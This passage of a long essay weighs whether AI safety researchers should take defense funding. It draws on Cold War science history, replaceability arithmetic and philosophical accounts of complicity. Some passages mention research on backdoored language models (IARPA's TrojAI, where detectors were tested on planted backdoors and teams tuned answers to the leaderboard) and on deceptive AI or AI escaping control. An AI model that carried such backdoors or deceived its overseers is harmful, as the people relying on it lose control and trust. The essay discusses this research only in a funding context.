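Someone considering a safety program should therefore examine its metrics as carefully as its topic. In IARPA's TrojAI program, teams capped their most confident answers because doing so improved their scores. A team that explained why backdoors form but didn't detect them any better would have gained nothing on the leaderboard.

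### Forman and Kevles on Cold War physics

Historians have argued for decades about how far military funders steer research, mostly in physics, because the military once paid for nearly all of it. Kaiser (2020), citing the historian Paul Forman in *Cold War Classroom*, puts the military's share of academic physics research funding in the United States at 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954. DoD's share of federal funding for university computer science is much lower, at about 44%.

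Forman argued in 1987 that physicists who did basic research for the military had only "the illusion of autonomy" and that American society used them far more than they used it. His fellow historian Daniel Kevles reached a very different conclusion in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990). He agrees that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but describes a field that flourished and diversified under them. Particle physics grew, and so did subjects with direct military uses, such as microelectronics. Wang compares the two accounts in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* and notes that, for Kevles, most physicists welcomed the change and were content to contribute to national security.

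Forman and Kevles could agree about who paid and how physicists felt, and still disagree about whether physicists were free to choose their research, because someone who shares the sponsor's aims is unlikely to notice the limits on their choices. Neither historian can show what American physics would have become with civilian money.

Particular cases support both of them. In 1957 Stanford physicists asked three agencies for a two-mile particle accelerator that would cost $78 million to build, offering little justification beyond its value to physics. Wang found that they privately preferred the Office of Naval Research (ONR) as the sponsor because it gave universities more autonomy than the Atomic Energy Commission did. President Eisenhower questioned why the military should pay for accelerators.

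Stuart Leslie's history of MIT and Stanford supports Forman. Leslie thought that military priorities had taken research in directions universities wouldn't otherwise have chosen, according to Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017). The historian Benjamin Wilson traces the field of nonlinear optics to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers, as Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports. Yet *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), a study of physicists' papers in two related fields, found the same people building military devices and working on fundamental questions, so military needs can create a field without preventing good science in it.

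The effect on students is easier to see. US universities awarded about 150 physics doctorates a year just before the Second World War and about 500 a year by 1951. Optica attributes part of this growth to military research money and says students concentrated on experimental physics because they saw that the jobs were there. Even if every professor had kept to their own subject, the next generation would have had a different mix of skills.

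### What the Navy did and didn't want to know about the ocean

In *Science on a Mission*, the historian Naomi Oreskes examines American oceanography, which the US Navy supported on a huge scale after the Second World War. She looks at what the Navy left unstudied as well as what it paid for, and argues that its support produced important knowledge along with large and lasting areas of ignorance.

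Submarine warfare depends on sonar, and rapid changes in water temperature interfere with it. The Navy therefore paid for research on the layer where temperature changes fastest with depth. Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of *Science on a Mission* describes how this attention to an otherwise neglected layer contributed to a major theory of deep-ocean circulation. The Navy changed how researchers thought about the ocean as well as what they measured, and in this case science gained.

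Marine biology did much worse. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives the example of Frederick Aldrich, who proposed in 1965 to study giant squid from Alvin, a Navy-funded research submersible. ONR didn't pay for the work. Oceanographers also knew little about how underwater sound affects marine animals, even though the Navy's own technology could harm them. When researchers later wanted to measure ocean warming by sending sound over long distances, public pressure forced them to investigate the effects on marine mammals first.

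Oreskes also blames Navy secrecy for delaying the theory of plate tectonics. In Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades*, she argues that scientists had laid the groundwork by the 1930s, but the Navy then kept much of the seafloor data classified. A researcher whose grant allows open publication doesn't face that problem, but military funding could still lead to the neglect of whole subjects.

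The oceanographer Melbourne Briscoe, who worked at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and later funded research at ONR, rejects most of Oreskes's argument. As far as he knows, the Navy never told his colleagues what to do. ONR found the best people and let them choose. He recalls that his group won ONR funding in the early 1970s and later came across an ONR document about the "military relevance" of their work. It described things the group had never proposed or discussed, which he says ONR staff had made up so that they could pay for the research.

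Briscoe knew the system from both sides and has an obvious stake in defending it. Still, his story gives readers, including those of Widder and colleagues, reason to be careful about treating an agency's paperwork as evidence of what researchers did. He also says that ONR funded studies of underwater sound and marine mammals without directing them at all, so a military sponsor can sometimes fund research on harm it causes.

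But Briscoe accepts that no agency can fund everything, and that an agency with particular interests may use them to choose between proposals. That is almost enough to support Oreskes's argument. If the Navy prefers physics to biology year after year, marine biology stays small even if nobody gives oceanographers orders. Civilian money could have filled the gap, but Briscoe notes that NSF had little to spend in the 1950s.

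### The price of changing a scientist's topic

The best estimate of how readily scientists change topics for money comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Scientists can send NIH their own ideas at any time, or they can answer a "request for applications", which sets aside money for particular topics. If scientists apply to work on an unfamiliar topic only when the reward is large, their applications show how much money it takes to get them to switch.

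Myers measured how far each request was from a scientist's earlier publications by comparing the texts. For documents a and b, the similarity score is

Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

where w(j, a) is the weight of topic j in document a. The weight is higher if the document uses the topic often, and lower if the topic is common in the literature as a whole. Two papers that keep mentioning the same rare virus therefore score much higher than two that keep mentioning cells. Myers then modeled each scientist's decision to apply, taking account of this similarity, the money available and the likely number of competitors.

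The main result is that expected funding must rise about fourfold to move a scientist's topic by one standard deviation. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an abstract of an earlier version that gives the increase as $1 million a year, which implies starting funding of about $330,000 a year.

One standard deviation isn't very far. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, while testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average in distance. The virologist would need the fourfold increase to be as willing to take on the HIV-related project as the dengue one.

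Familiarity affected scientists' decisions to apply much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on that decision as being at the 80th percentile.

A sponsor with a limited budget will therefore do better to look for people who already work near its problem than to persuade others to change topics. That fits Briscoe's memory, since scientists whom ONR chose for their existing interests would hardly have felt steered. It is also consistent with Oreskes, because an agency can change a field by choosing which scientists can expand their groups.

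Getting researchers to change topic probably takes less money in AI than in biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment can easily cost over $100,000, while a machine-learning group can often switch topics with a new dataset and the same computers. Students have less invested in a subject, so attracting them should take even less. A DARPA program could therefore shift AI researchers further than the NIH figures suggest.

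Steering isn't necessarily bad for the science, either. NIH staff told Myers that they used requests to fill gaps in scientists' proposals, and Myers found that the requests attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost. A defense agency could use requests in the same way to support a neglected part of AI safety.

### Which safety problems suit a defense sponsor

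Defense agencies complained about unreliable neural networks before they became enthusiastic about them. Funding calls from 2017 and 2018 that Widder and colleagues read mention the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several calls ruled out proposals that used it. A 2020 call on adversarial machine learning warned that tiny changes in conditions could easily defeat such systems, and a 2021 call noted that they offer few guarantees about their behavior. In 2022 DARPA wanted autonomous systems that people could trust, because it considered trust essential for DoD to adopt them.

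A civilian safety researcher could have written many of those complaints. Backdoors, deceptive inputs and failures in unfamiliar conditions all suit a defense sponsor, so someone who already studies them may not have to change their research much. Some work on AI that escapes its developers' control also fits, because DARPA's AI Forge program lists that topic and DARPA funds AE Studio's research on hidden deception.

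The fit is likely to be worse where the danger comes from the sponsor itself, or from using AI as the sponsor intends. Examples include whether a military model should refuse an unlawful order, whether AI could help a small group take power with the support of the armed forces, and how rival governments could check each other's promises to limit military AI. These are the closest equivalents to the question of how sonar affects whales. Some officials may well want answers, and DoD has its own reasons to prevent an accidental war. Nobody seems to have counted how often defense solicitations include such questions, so the prediction of a worse fit is a guess based on the agencies' interests and the history of oceanography.

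A sponsor's idea of the threat can also narrow research on a topic that both the sponsor and the researchers care about. TrojAI assumed an attacker, so its testers judged detectors on backdoors they had planted themselves. A detector's success at finding those backdoors is only weak evidence that it can find hidden behavior that training produced by accident.

How much the funder's steering matters depends on who else is paying. Companies and foundations steer research too, but researchers can still make progress on a problem that DARPA ignores if another funder supports it.

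### Signs to watch for in a research group

People don't report their own motives very reliably. Oceanographers liked to say that they had "painted their projects blue", meaning that they had pretended their work was useful to the Navy to get its money. Oreskes thinks that they had instead shared many of the Navy's aims and afterwards "painted their projects white". Watkins and Ohnesorge suggest that they may have partly deceived themselves. A group's old proposals, emails and project lists are therefore better evidence of the funder's influence than what its members say about it.

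Some of these signs have innocent explanations, but several together would be worrying:

- The group dropped projects soon after the award, and nobody can give a scientific reason.
- Its proposals describe a military use that its papers and talks never mention. This may be harmless decoration, as in Briscoe's story, or the group may be hiding something from its readers.
- Members spend months raising a score that they privately consider a poor measure of safety.
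- New students can get a salary for working on the sponsor's problem, but have to teach if they want to study anything else.
- The group has started to treat every failure of a model as the work of an adversary.
- It builds software or collects data in a form that suits the sponsor's tests and is awkward for anything else.
- A senior member publicly supports a policy that would bring the group more funding, and plays down evidence against it.
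- People hesitate to propose a study that might embarrass the sponsor, even though the sponsor has never objected to one.
- Nobody can say what the group would work on if the program ended next month.

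## Estimating what declining a grant would change

A common argument for accepting the money is that someone else will take it if I refuse. Knowing what a group would work on without its defense program helps to test this argument. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would do better without such research but says, correctly, that another scientist would otherwise take the job. Glover noted that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way, and that the argument would work just as well for a hired killer. Few people would accept it from a killer, but Glover thought that anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences would find it hard to refute.

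Safety research complicates the argument because it may do good as well as harm. If an equally good team would take the grant, the safety benefit would also happen anyway, and a researcher might do better to work on something else. The commenter who defended AICRAFT assumed instead that any replacements would do the work worse.

### Where the money goes

*Fungibility* is how easily people can replace money or move it to another use. Declining a grant can involve three kinds of fungibility.

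If a researcher declines a grant, the agency may fund the next proposal on its list. Declining then changes who does the work, and perhaps how well they do it, but DoD still gets its research. Replacement is more likely when many strong teams have applied than when a program manager has planned a project around one person's ideas. The agency could also spend the money on a different topic, which might be more or less harmful than the original one.

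The researcher may find other money for the same project, for example from NSF. In that case little safety research is lost by declining, but declining may not prevent much military use either, because DoD's engineers can read the paper and download any public code. If the NSF grant would otherwise have gone to another applicant, the refusal has also displaced that person's project.

An award can also free a group's other funds. Suppose a professor was going to spend $300,000 of unrestricted gifts on backdoor detection, and DARPA offers to pay for it. The detection work happens either way, so the award adds whatever the professor now spends the $300,000 on. That might be research on verifying limits on military AI, which DARPA might never have funded, or something the professor's critics would object to even more than backdoor detection.

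### A formula for a single decision

The effect of accepting an award is roughly

A − p × R − B

where A is the outcome of the work one would do with the award, p is the chance that the agency would otherwise fund a replacement, R is the outcome of the replacement's work, and B is the outcome of the work one would do after declining. A includes anything the group does with money the award has freed. If the same project would go ahead with other funding, it appears in both A and B and cancels out.

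It helps to estimate the safety benefit and the military harm separately. Combining them at the start would hide people's main disagreement, which is over how bad it is to help the military.

Here is an invented example. DARPA offers a university group a two-year 6.1 award to detect backdoors in language models. Call the project's expected safety benefit 100 safety points and its expected military harm 100 harm points. These are separate scales, so the equal numbers don't mean that the two cancel out. If the group declines, there is an 80% chance that DARPA will fund another team whose work is 60% as good. That team would produce 60 points of each kind, since a better detector is also more useful to the military. The first group would use a smaller foundation grant to study a different safety problem, worth 30 safety points and 10 harm points. The effects of accepting are:

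safety: 100 − 0.8 × 60 − 30 = 22

harm: 100 − 0.8 × 60 − 10 = 42

To compare the two scales, the group has to judge how bad a harm point is relative to how good a safety point is. Suppose its members think it is 40% as bad. The added harm then counts as 0.4 × 42 = 16.8 safety points, and accepting is better by 5.2 points. If they put the figure above about 52%, declining is better.

The table keeps the 40% figure and changes the other assumptions.

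| Case | Chance of replacement | Replacement's quality | Safety value of alternative work | Safety effect | Harm effect | Net effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 60% | 30 | +22 | +42 | +5.2 |
| Replacement nearly as good | 80% | 95% | 30 | −6 | +14 | −11.6 |
| Rare skill | 20% | 40% | 30 | +62 | +82 | +29.2 |
| Rare skill, better alternative | 20% | 40% | 80 | +12 | +82 | −20.8 |

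If another group would take the grant and do the work nearly as well, the first group should decline, because accepting would mean giving up its own alternative to do work that would probably get done anyway. "Someone else will take it" is therefore often a better reason to decline safety funding than to accept it. Accepting is much more attractive if the group has a rare skill, unless it could do something almost as valuable elsewhere, as people with rare skills often can.

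Being hard to replace strengthens the case for accepting only if the project does more good than harm. For someone who considers a harm point 1.5 times as bad as a safety point is good, accepting produces a net loss of 41 points in the starting case and 61 in the rare-skill case. A researcher who opposes military research and is hard to replace has more reason to refuse, because the refusal is more likely to prevent some of the work.

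The result also depends heavily on whether a better team does more harm. Suppose the military would get as much use from the weaker detector, so that the replacement also produces 100 harm points. Accepting in the starting case then adds only 10 harm points instead of 42. This assumption is the most favorable to taking the money, and it is close to what the AICRAFT commenter seems to have had in mind. But it seems unlikely to hold for a tool whose military value depends on how well it works.

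### What happens to the other team

The formula ignores what the replacement team would do without the award. In his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), Benjamin Todd criticizes this sort of simple comparison for leaving out the "Iteration Effect", in which the runner-up for a job takes a different job, which displaces a third person, and so on.

Counting what the second team would do without the award can reverse the answer. In the case where the replacement is nearly as good, suppose the second team also has alternative work worth 30 safety points and 10 harm points. If the first team accepts, there is an 80% chance that this frees the second team to do that work. This adds 24 safety points and 8 harm points to the effect of accepting, and the net result changes from −11.6 to +9.2. If the teams were identical and replacement were certain, it wouldn't matter which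 of them took the award.

So the case for leaving a grant to an equally good team depends on having more useful alternative work than that team has. Glover thought this would often be true of his weapons scientist. The other applicants probably aren't choosing jobs for their value to society, so their alternative work is less likely to be useful than the work of someone who is. This argument is less convincing for backdoor detection, where the runner-up may well be another safety researcher.

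The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas but later warned people against relying on it. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) points out that employers often can't fill a skilled job at the same salary, and that the best candidate may be much better than the next. Even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a lot of harm. The organization apologized for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple version of the idea, including as a partial defense of harmful jobs.

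80,000 Hours suggested asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. A grant applicant could ask the program manager how many proposals the reviewers considered good enough to fund, and whether the money from a declined award would stay with the same topic. The manager may not answer, so the applicant could also check how many other groups publish on the problem. Even a rough estimate of p, the chance of replacement, lets the applicant test how much it affects the decision. In the starting case, accepting remains better until p passes about 94%, so a more precise estimate probably wouldn't change the decision. The value of the alternative work matters more in this case. If it were worth 36 safety points instead of 30, the group should decline.

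### Whether defense research displaces other research

All of this treats the rest of the field as fixed, but defense money might change how much research others fund. It could *crowd out* private research, for instance if companies stop paying for work the government now funds, or if both compete for the same engineers. Or it could *crowd in* private research, if companies build on government-funded work.

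*The intellectual spoils of war?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2023) found that a 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by 5% to 6% on average, an effect called crowding in. The study used data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may fund research in industries where companies were about to spend more anyway. The economists therefore used predicted changes in defense research spending, which presumably depend more on military and political priorities than on an industry's prospects.

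Those are percentages, so the amount in dollars depends on how much companies and the government were already spending. Suppose companies in an industry spend $100 million on research and the government spends $20 million. An extra $2 million of government money would bring $5 million to $6 million from companies. If the amounts were reversed, an extra $10 million from the government would bring only about $1 million from companies.

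This is good evidence against the idea that defense research uses up a fixed supply of money and talent. It's much less informative about one university grant, because Moretti and colleagues studied companies and measured changes in government spending. A professor who declines an award usually leaves the agency's budget unchanged. The result is more relevant to AE Studio's hope that successful pilots would lead to much larger government funding. If they did, private research might well grow too.

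Crowding in would add to both the benefits and the harms, though. Companies that follow DARPA into backdoor detection could produce better safety tools and more dependable weapons. The economists also found that government spending in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. Safety researchers may welcome that, but people worried about an arms race may not.

### George the chemist

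Many people feel that calculations like these miss something. The best-known statement of that objection is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist says that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. He admits that he is making the offer partly because this other candidate alarms him.

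A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much overall well-being they produce, would tell George to accept. Williams thought this was wrong. In his view, utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so it makes no difference to them that the rival, not George, would be advancing the weapons. They would expect George to set aside a conviction on which he may have built his life because of what somebody else plans to do. Williams called this "an attack on his integrity", and by integrity he meant the connection between people's actions and their deepest commitments.

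Williams argued that counting George's distress as a disadvantage of accepting the job misunderstands it. George feels distressed because he thinks the work is wrong, and he doesn't see his reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary. If the calculation showed that he should accept, a consistent utilitarian would also have to regard the distress as irrational and give it little or no weight.

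But integrity wasn't an absolute rule for Williams. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. He didn't say exactly what separates the two cases, and a researcher with a defense grant falls somewhere between them. Detecting backdoors isn't weapons research, and the possible safety benefits are large. But for a person who has spent years campaigning against military AI, accepting a DARPA award could be quite close to taking George's job.

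### Replies to Williams

MacAskill argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) that it is often better to take a well-paid but morally controversial job, such as one at an arms company, and give much of the pay to charity than to earn less in an innocuous job. For both kinds of job, he compared what a worker does with what their replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and their replacement would have saved nine, the worker adds only one. Someone in a harmful industry makes nobody worse off if their replacement would do the same harm to the same people.

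MacAskill was willing to accept Williams's verdict on George but thought that few career choices resemble George's. Many people have no deep commitment against the job. Others have one that rests on a mistake, like a climate campaigner who refuses a petrochemical job without realizing that donating from her salary would do more for the climate. Friedrich Engels hated working in a capitalist firm but used the money to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill saw great integrity in that. On this view, a researcher who refuses defense money to reduce killing should check whether refusing would reduce it.

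A grant recipient is in a weaker position than MacAskill's donors, who can give their pay to whatever cause they think best, because a grant pays for research the agency chose. MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories inefficiently for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. A DARPA-funded team can't justify deliberately poor work in the same way, because a worse detector would also be worse for safety. Glover had doubts about this kind of plan, because a weapons scientist who works as slowly as possible without getting fired has to deceive colleagues all the time and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of life.

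Glover still disagreed with Williams about integrity. He thought that refusing in order to keep one's own hands clean, when other people suffer as a result, shows too much concern for oneself. He also thought that a person can reflect on a strong moral feeling and set it aside without losing their integrity. For Glover, one can admire the character of someone who refuses and also think the refusal was a mistake.

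But Glover didn't conclude that the weapons scientist should take the job, because he thought the side effects usually favor refusing. A principled refusal may make the research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Williams expected less from such effects, since George isn't prominent and other people's minds were probably made up already. That seems right for an unknown graduate, but less so for an established researcher in a field as small as AI safety.

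### One refusal and many

Multiplying the effect of one refusal by the number of refusals can give a badly wrong estimate of a boycott's effect. Suppose a program plans to make six awards and receives ten proposals good enough to fund. The agency can still make all six awards if up to four teams withdraw, but a fifth refusal leaves one award unfilled, and seven refusals leave three unfilled. Because the first refusal doesn't reduce the number of awards, multiplying its effect by seven would wrongly suggest that the boycott had stopped nothing.

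Glover called a sharp cutoff like this an absolute threshold. Below it, an extra refusal doesn't change the number of awards. But the quality of the work may fall gradually as better teams drop out, and each step may be too small to notice. Glover argued that people shouldn't count such small effects as zero. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, but all the lunches are still gone. He concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch.

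For a researcher deciding alone, p depends on what others will do. Replacement in this program is almost certain if nobody else plans to refuse, and impossible if exactly four teams have already withdrawn. In the two-year backdoor example, with no chance of replacement, accepting adds 70 safety points and 90 harm points. If harm is weighted at 40%, accepting is better by 34 points, so a successful boycott would be a substantial loss. At 150%, accepting is worse by 65 points, and the boycott does much more good than a single refusal would. People organizing a boycott should therefore compare the whole program with and without the boycott, including the safety research that would be lost.

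A refusal can also affect whether others refuse. Glover called this process a spiral, and gave the example of small political parties, which attract more voters once they seem to have a chance. He admitted that predicting when a spiral will start or how fast it will grow is very hard. Physicists and computer scientists tried to organize a joint refusal over missile defense in the 1980s, which provides some history to learn from.

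Glover didn't think it helped to ask "What if everyone did that?" "What if every scientist worked on chemical weapons?" sounds alarming. But the weapons scientist can describe the choice more fully and ask what would happen if every scientist took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. The answer is then much the same as for one person.

Fairness may be a better reason to join a boycott that others have begun. Glover accepted that it's unfair to stop helping push a car when this leaves the others with more work, but he saw nothing unfair about staying home from an election that one's party will win anyway. A researcher who takes a boycotted grant is more like the person who stops pushing, because colleagues have given up money for a boycott that the researcher makes less likely to work. *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for a Pomona College ethics course,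 replies that people who care about fairness object to someone not doing their part even when it burdens nobody. Neither version of the fairness argument gives a researcher who thinks the boycott is a mistake much reason to join it.

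## Judging responsibility for later use in weapons

A researcher may be sure that declining a grant would have changed nothing and still feel responsible when the work ends up in a weapon. Philosophers discuss this as *complicity*, moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. They disagree about whether someone can be complicit if their contribution made no difference to the outcome.

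Three invented cases, all paid for by DARPA, help to compare their views:

- *The theorem.* A university group proves a limit on how far small changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer, and publishes the proof. Years later a contractor uses it to design a drone's targeting software.
- *The testing tool.* A group releases open-source software for attacking and testing image classifiers. A military AI office adopts it, as happened with some of GARD's tools, and uses it to test the drone.
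- *The tuned detector.* A group adjusts its detector of deceptive images to the drone's own sensors, so that an enemy can't fool the targeting system.

Suppose the military then uses the drone in a strike that is clearly wrong.

### Lepora and Goodin's factors

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) distinguishes people who contribute to a wrong from people who carry it out together. Contributors bear responsibility only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have found out, that they might be contributing to an act and that the act was wrong.

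Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their account of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness here means how bad the wrong itself is, and in the drone cases the wrong is the strike. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, so the teller's blame is zero. A contributor who dislikes the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame through the first part of the formula, and sharing the purpose adds more blame. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is a checklist. Oddly, the second part omits badness, so sharing a thief's purpose could count as much as sharing a mass murderer's, unless the measure of shared purpose already accounts for badness.

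The size of the contribution depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality:

centrality = probability of the ways the wrong could happen that require the contribution / probability of all the ways it could happen

Suppose a strike could happen with a detector the research group tuned (a probability of 0.5), with a rival's detector (0.3) or with no detector (0.2). The group's work is necessary only in the first case, so its centrality is 0.5. A likely replacement therefore reduces a researcher's share of the blame without removing it. A mathematician's theorem that is necessary in only one case, with a probability of 0.01, has a centrality of 0.01. Lepora and Goodin judge all this by what people could reasonably have expected when they acted, so the mathematician isn't more to blame because a contractor happened to find the paper.

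Contributors also bear more responsibility if their contribution comes late in the chain of events, if nobody can undo it, or if they helped make the plan. The table applies the main factors to the three cases.

| Factor | Theorem | Testing tool | Tuned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| How essential | Rarely, since engineers can build a targeting system without a proof | Somewhat, though other tools exist | Possibly essential to this system |
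| How close | Many people's decisions come between the proof and the strike | Military staff must choose the tool and act on the results | Very close, as part of the targeting system |
| How foreseeable | Some military use, but no particular weapon | Likely, if the funder wanted a handover | Certain |
| How reversible | Not at all after publication | The group can stop maintaining it, but others keep their copies | The group can withdraw before delivery |
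| Shared purpose | Probably little beyond understanding classifiers | Reliable AI, perhaps including military AI | Making this targeting system work |

The researchers who proved the theorem can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have foreseen a military use. Connecticut Public (2014) reported that the security analyst Peter Singer was impatient with a researcher who was building a baseball-playing robot for the Navy and saw no connection with war. Singer compared intercepting a fly ball to intercepting a missile. The University of Michigan's STPP program (2026) found that security agencies have long funded academic research with no apparent link to weapons because they expect it to help them one day. *The Lie of "It's Just Math"* (2020), an appeal to mathematicians to stop working for the military, warns that their work isn't too abstract to be useful. But the researchers' blame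 is low, because foreseeing some military use is very different from foreseeing this strike, and the theorem contributed little to it.

The group that tuned the detector may be more than complicit. In Reagle's examples, a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to later harm but may be blameless, while consultants who customize and install a system for an oppressive regime to track innocent people are joint wrongdoers. The group is closer to the consultants, especially if it knows what kind of strikes the military is planning.

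Someone can be clearly complicit without having acted wrongly overall. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the same framework to doctors at fertility clinics that push unproven treatments. They conclude that a complicit doctor has a case to answer, and can answer it by challenging the practice, reducing their own part in it, or openly explaining why they continue while raising their concerns. The testing tool's developers could similarly refuse requests for features that only a weapons program needs, or argue in public that better testing prevents mistaken strikes.

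### Kutz on joining a collective act

Lepora and Goodin require at least a possible contribution, but the philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can be accountable without making any difference. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes Kutz's main example, the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which about 1,000 planes with 8,000 crew members killed perhaps 35,000 civilians. The same number would have died with 999 planes, so each crew could say that it changed nothing. Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what they do together, whatever difference each of them made. Levine wouldn't accuse any crew member of homicide, but thinks that they, unlike someone who was at home in Iowa at the time, should feel regret and examine their part in the bombing.

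Lepora and Goodin treat Dresden differently. They argue that on an ordinary raid, some victims of one plane's bombs would have survived the bombs from all the other planes. Even in a firestorm, each crew's bombs might have mattered if other planes had failed. They add that the crews carried out the bombing together, and that this is worse than contributing to it.

Kutz holds that blame doesn't depend on making a difference, so a researcher can't defend taking a grant by saying that someone else would have taken it. The dispute is then over whether the researcher joined the military's project at all. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) discusses two of Kutz's examples. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe that some go into land mines. In the other, Miriam, who leans toward pacifism, works in a university laboratory on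 technology that the Defense Department is funding and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't disown its goal.

This seems right for the tuned detector. Nobody could explain why the group chose those sensors and error rates without mentioning the targeting system. It's much less convincing for the theorem, because mathematicians prove similar theorems with civilian grants for the same reasons. The testing tool is harder to judge. A group that posts its code and does no further work on it has hardly joined in the military's work, while one that spends years fixing bugs for the military office looks more like the engineer with the control modules.

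Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people easily compartmentalize their work. She would ask whether a person can coherently call their work harmless, given the rules and aims of the institution that defines their professional role. Staff at a defense research center, whose tasks come from DoD, would probably have a weaker case than a professor with a grant. Lawson (2013) widens Kutz's principle by blaming people who knowingly participate in a collective harm, even without intending to. It would then be harder for the testing tool's maintainers to defend themselves by saying they only wanted good software.

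### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense, is about acts with both a good and a bad effect. In its standard form, such an act is permissible if:

1. the act isn't wrong in itself;
2. the person intends only the good effect;
3. the bad effect isn't the means to the good one; and
4. the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

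The theorem easily meets the first three conditions. There is nothing wrong with proving it, the researchers want to understand classifiers, and that understanding doesn't depend on anyone being killed. The fourth condition is difficult to apply because they can't list the theorem's future uses, but the same is true of most mathematics. The testing tool also does well, since its developers want fewer failures and a wrongful strike doesn't help them achieve that.

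The judgment about the tuned detector depends largely on the good effect the group intends. If the aim is to stop the drone from mistaking a school bus for a tank, nobody's death is a means to it. If the aim is to help win battles by destroying targets, killing the people in them may well be part of the means, and the group would need to argue that the killing itself is justified. Many researchers would have both aims. The doctrine gives them a strong reason to emphasize the first, and Pauer-Studer's warning that people under suspicion describe their actions favorably applies to them too.

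A detector could save civilians by preventing mistaken identifications, but it could also help the military fight an unjust war by making the drone more dependable. A group that considers only the detector's effect on mistakes leaves out its possible contribution to such a war.

### The refusals of Wiener and Kuipers

According to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener built a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. Soon afterwards, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener published his refusal in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information isn't necessarily innocent, and that he had to take responsibility for choosing who received his ideas. He also said he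 didn't expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

Wiener knew that the company could get the paper from the government, and he called his protest "pro forma". *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), a reply in a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honorable but of limited use. By Lepora and Goodin's measure, Wiener would have contributed almost nothing by sending the paper himself. But he was glad of the chance to raise the issue in public, and he wanted other scientists to remember the letter when they faced similar requests.

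The letter is weaker as a prediction. Wiener believed that guided missiles could have no practical use except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. More than half a century later, Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War* asked whether precise guidance had made bombing much less deadly for civilians than in earlier wars. Researchers who refuse because of a weapon's expected effects can be as wrong about those effects as researchers who accept.

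Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, worked on "cognitive maps", a robot's representation of the space around it, and spent a postdoctoral year on DARPA funding. Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust* reports that he then found that the only sponsors interested in the work wanted it for cruise missiles. He decided never to take military money again and moved to other problems, including AI in medicine, while continuing to publish.

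Kuipers agrees that military agencies fund valuable and virtuous research. He refuses their funding anyway because, as he told Trinity News, "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". Showing him that a particular grant was harmless wouldn't change his answer, since he means his refusal as a message to other people.

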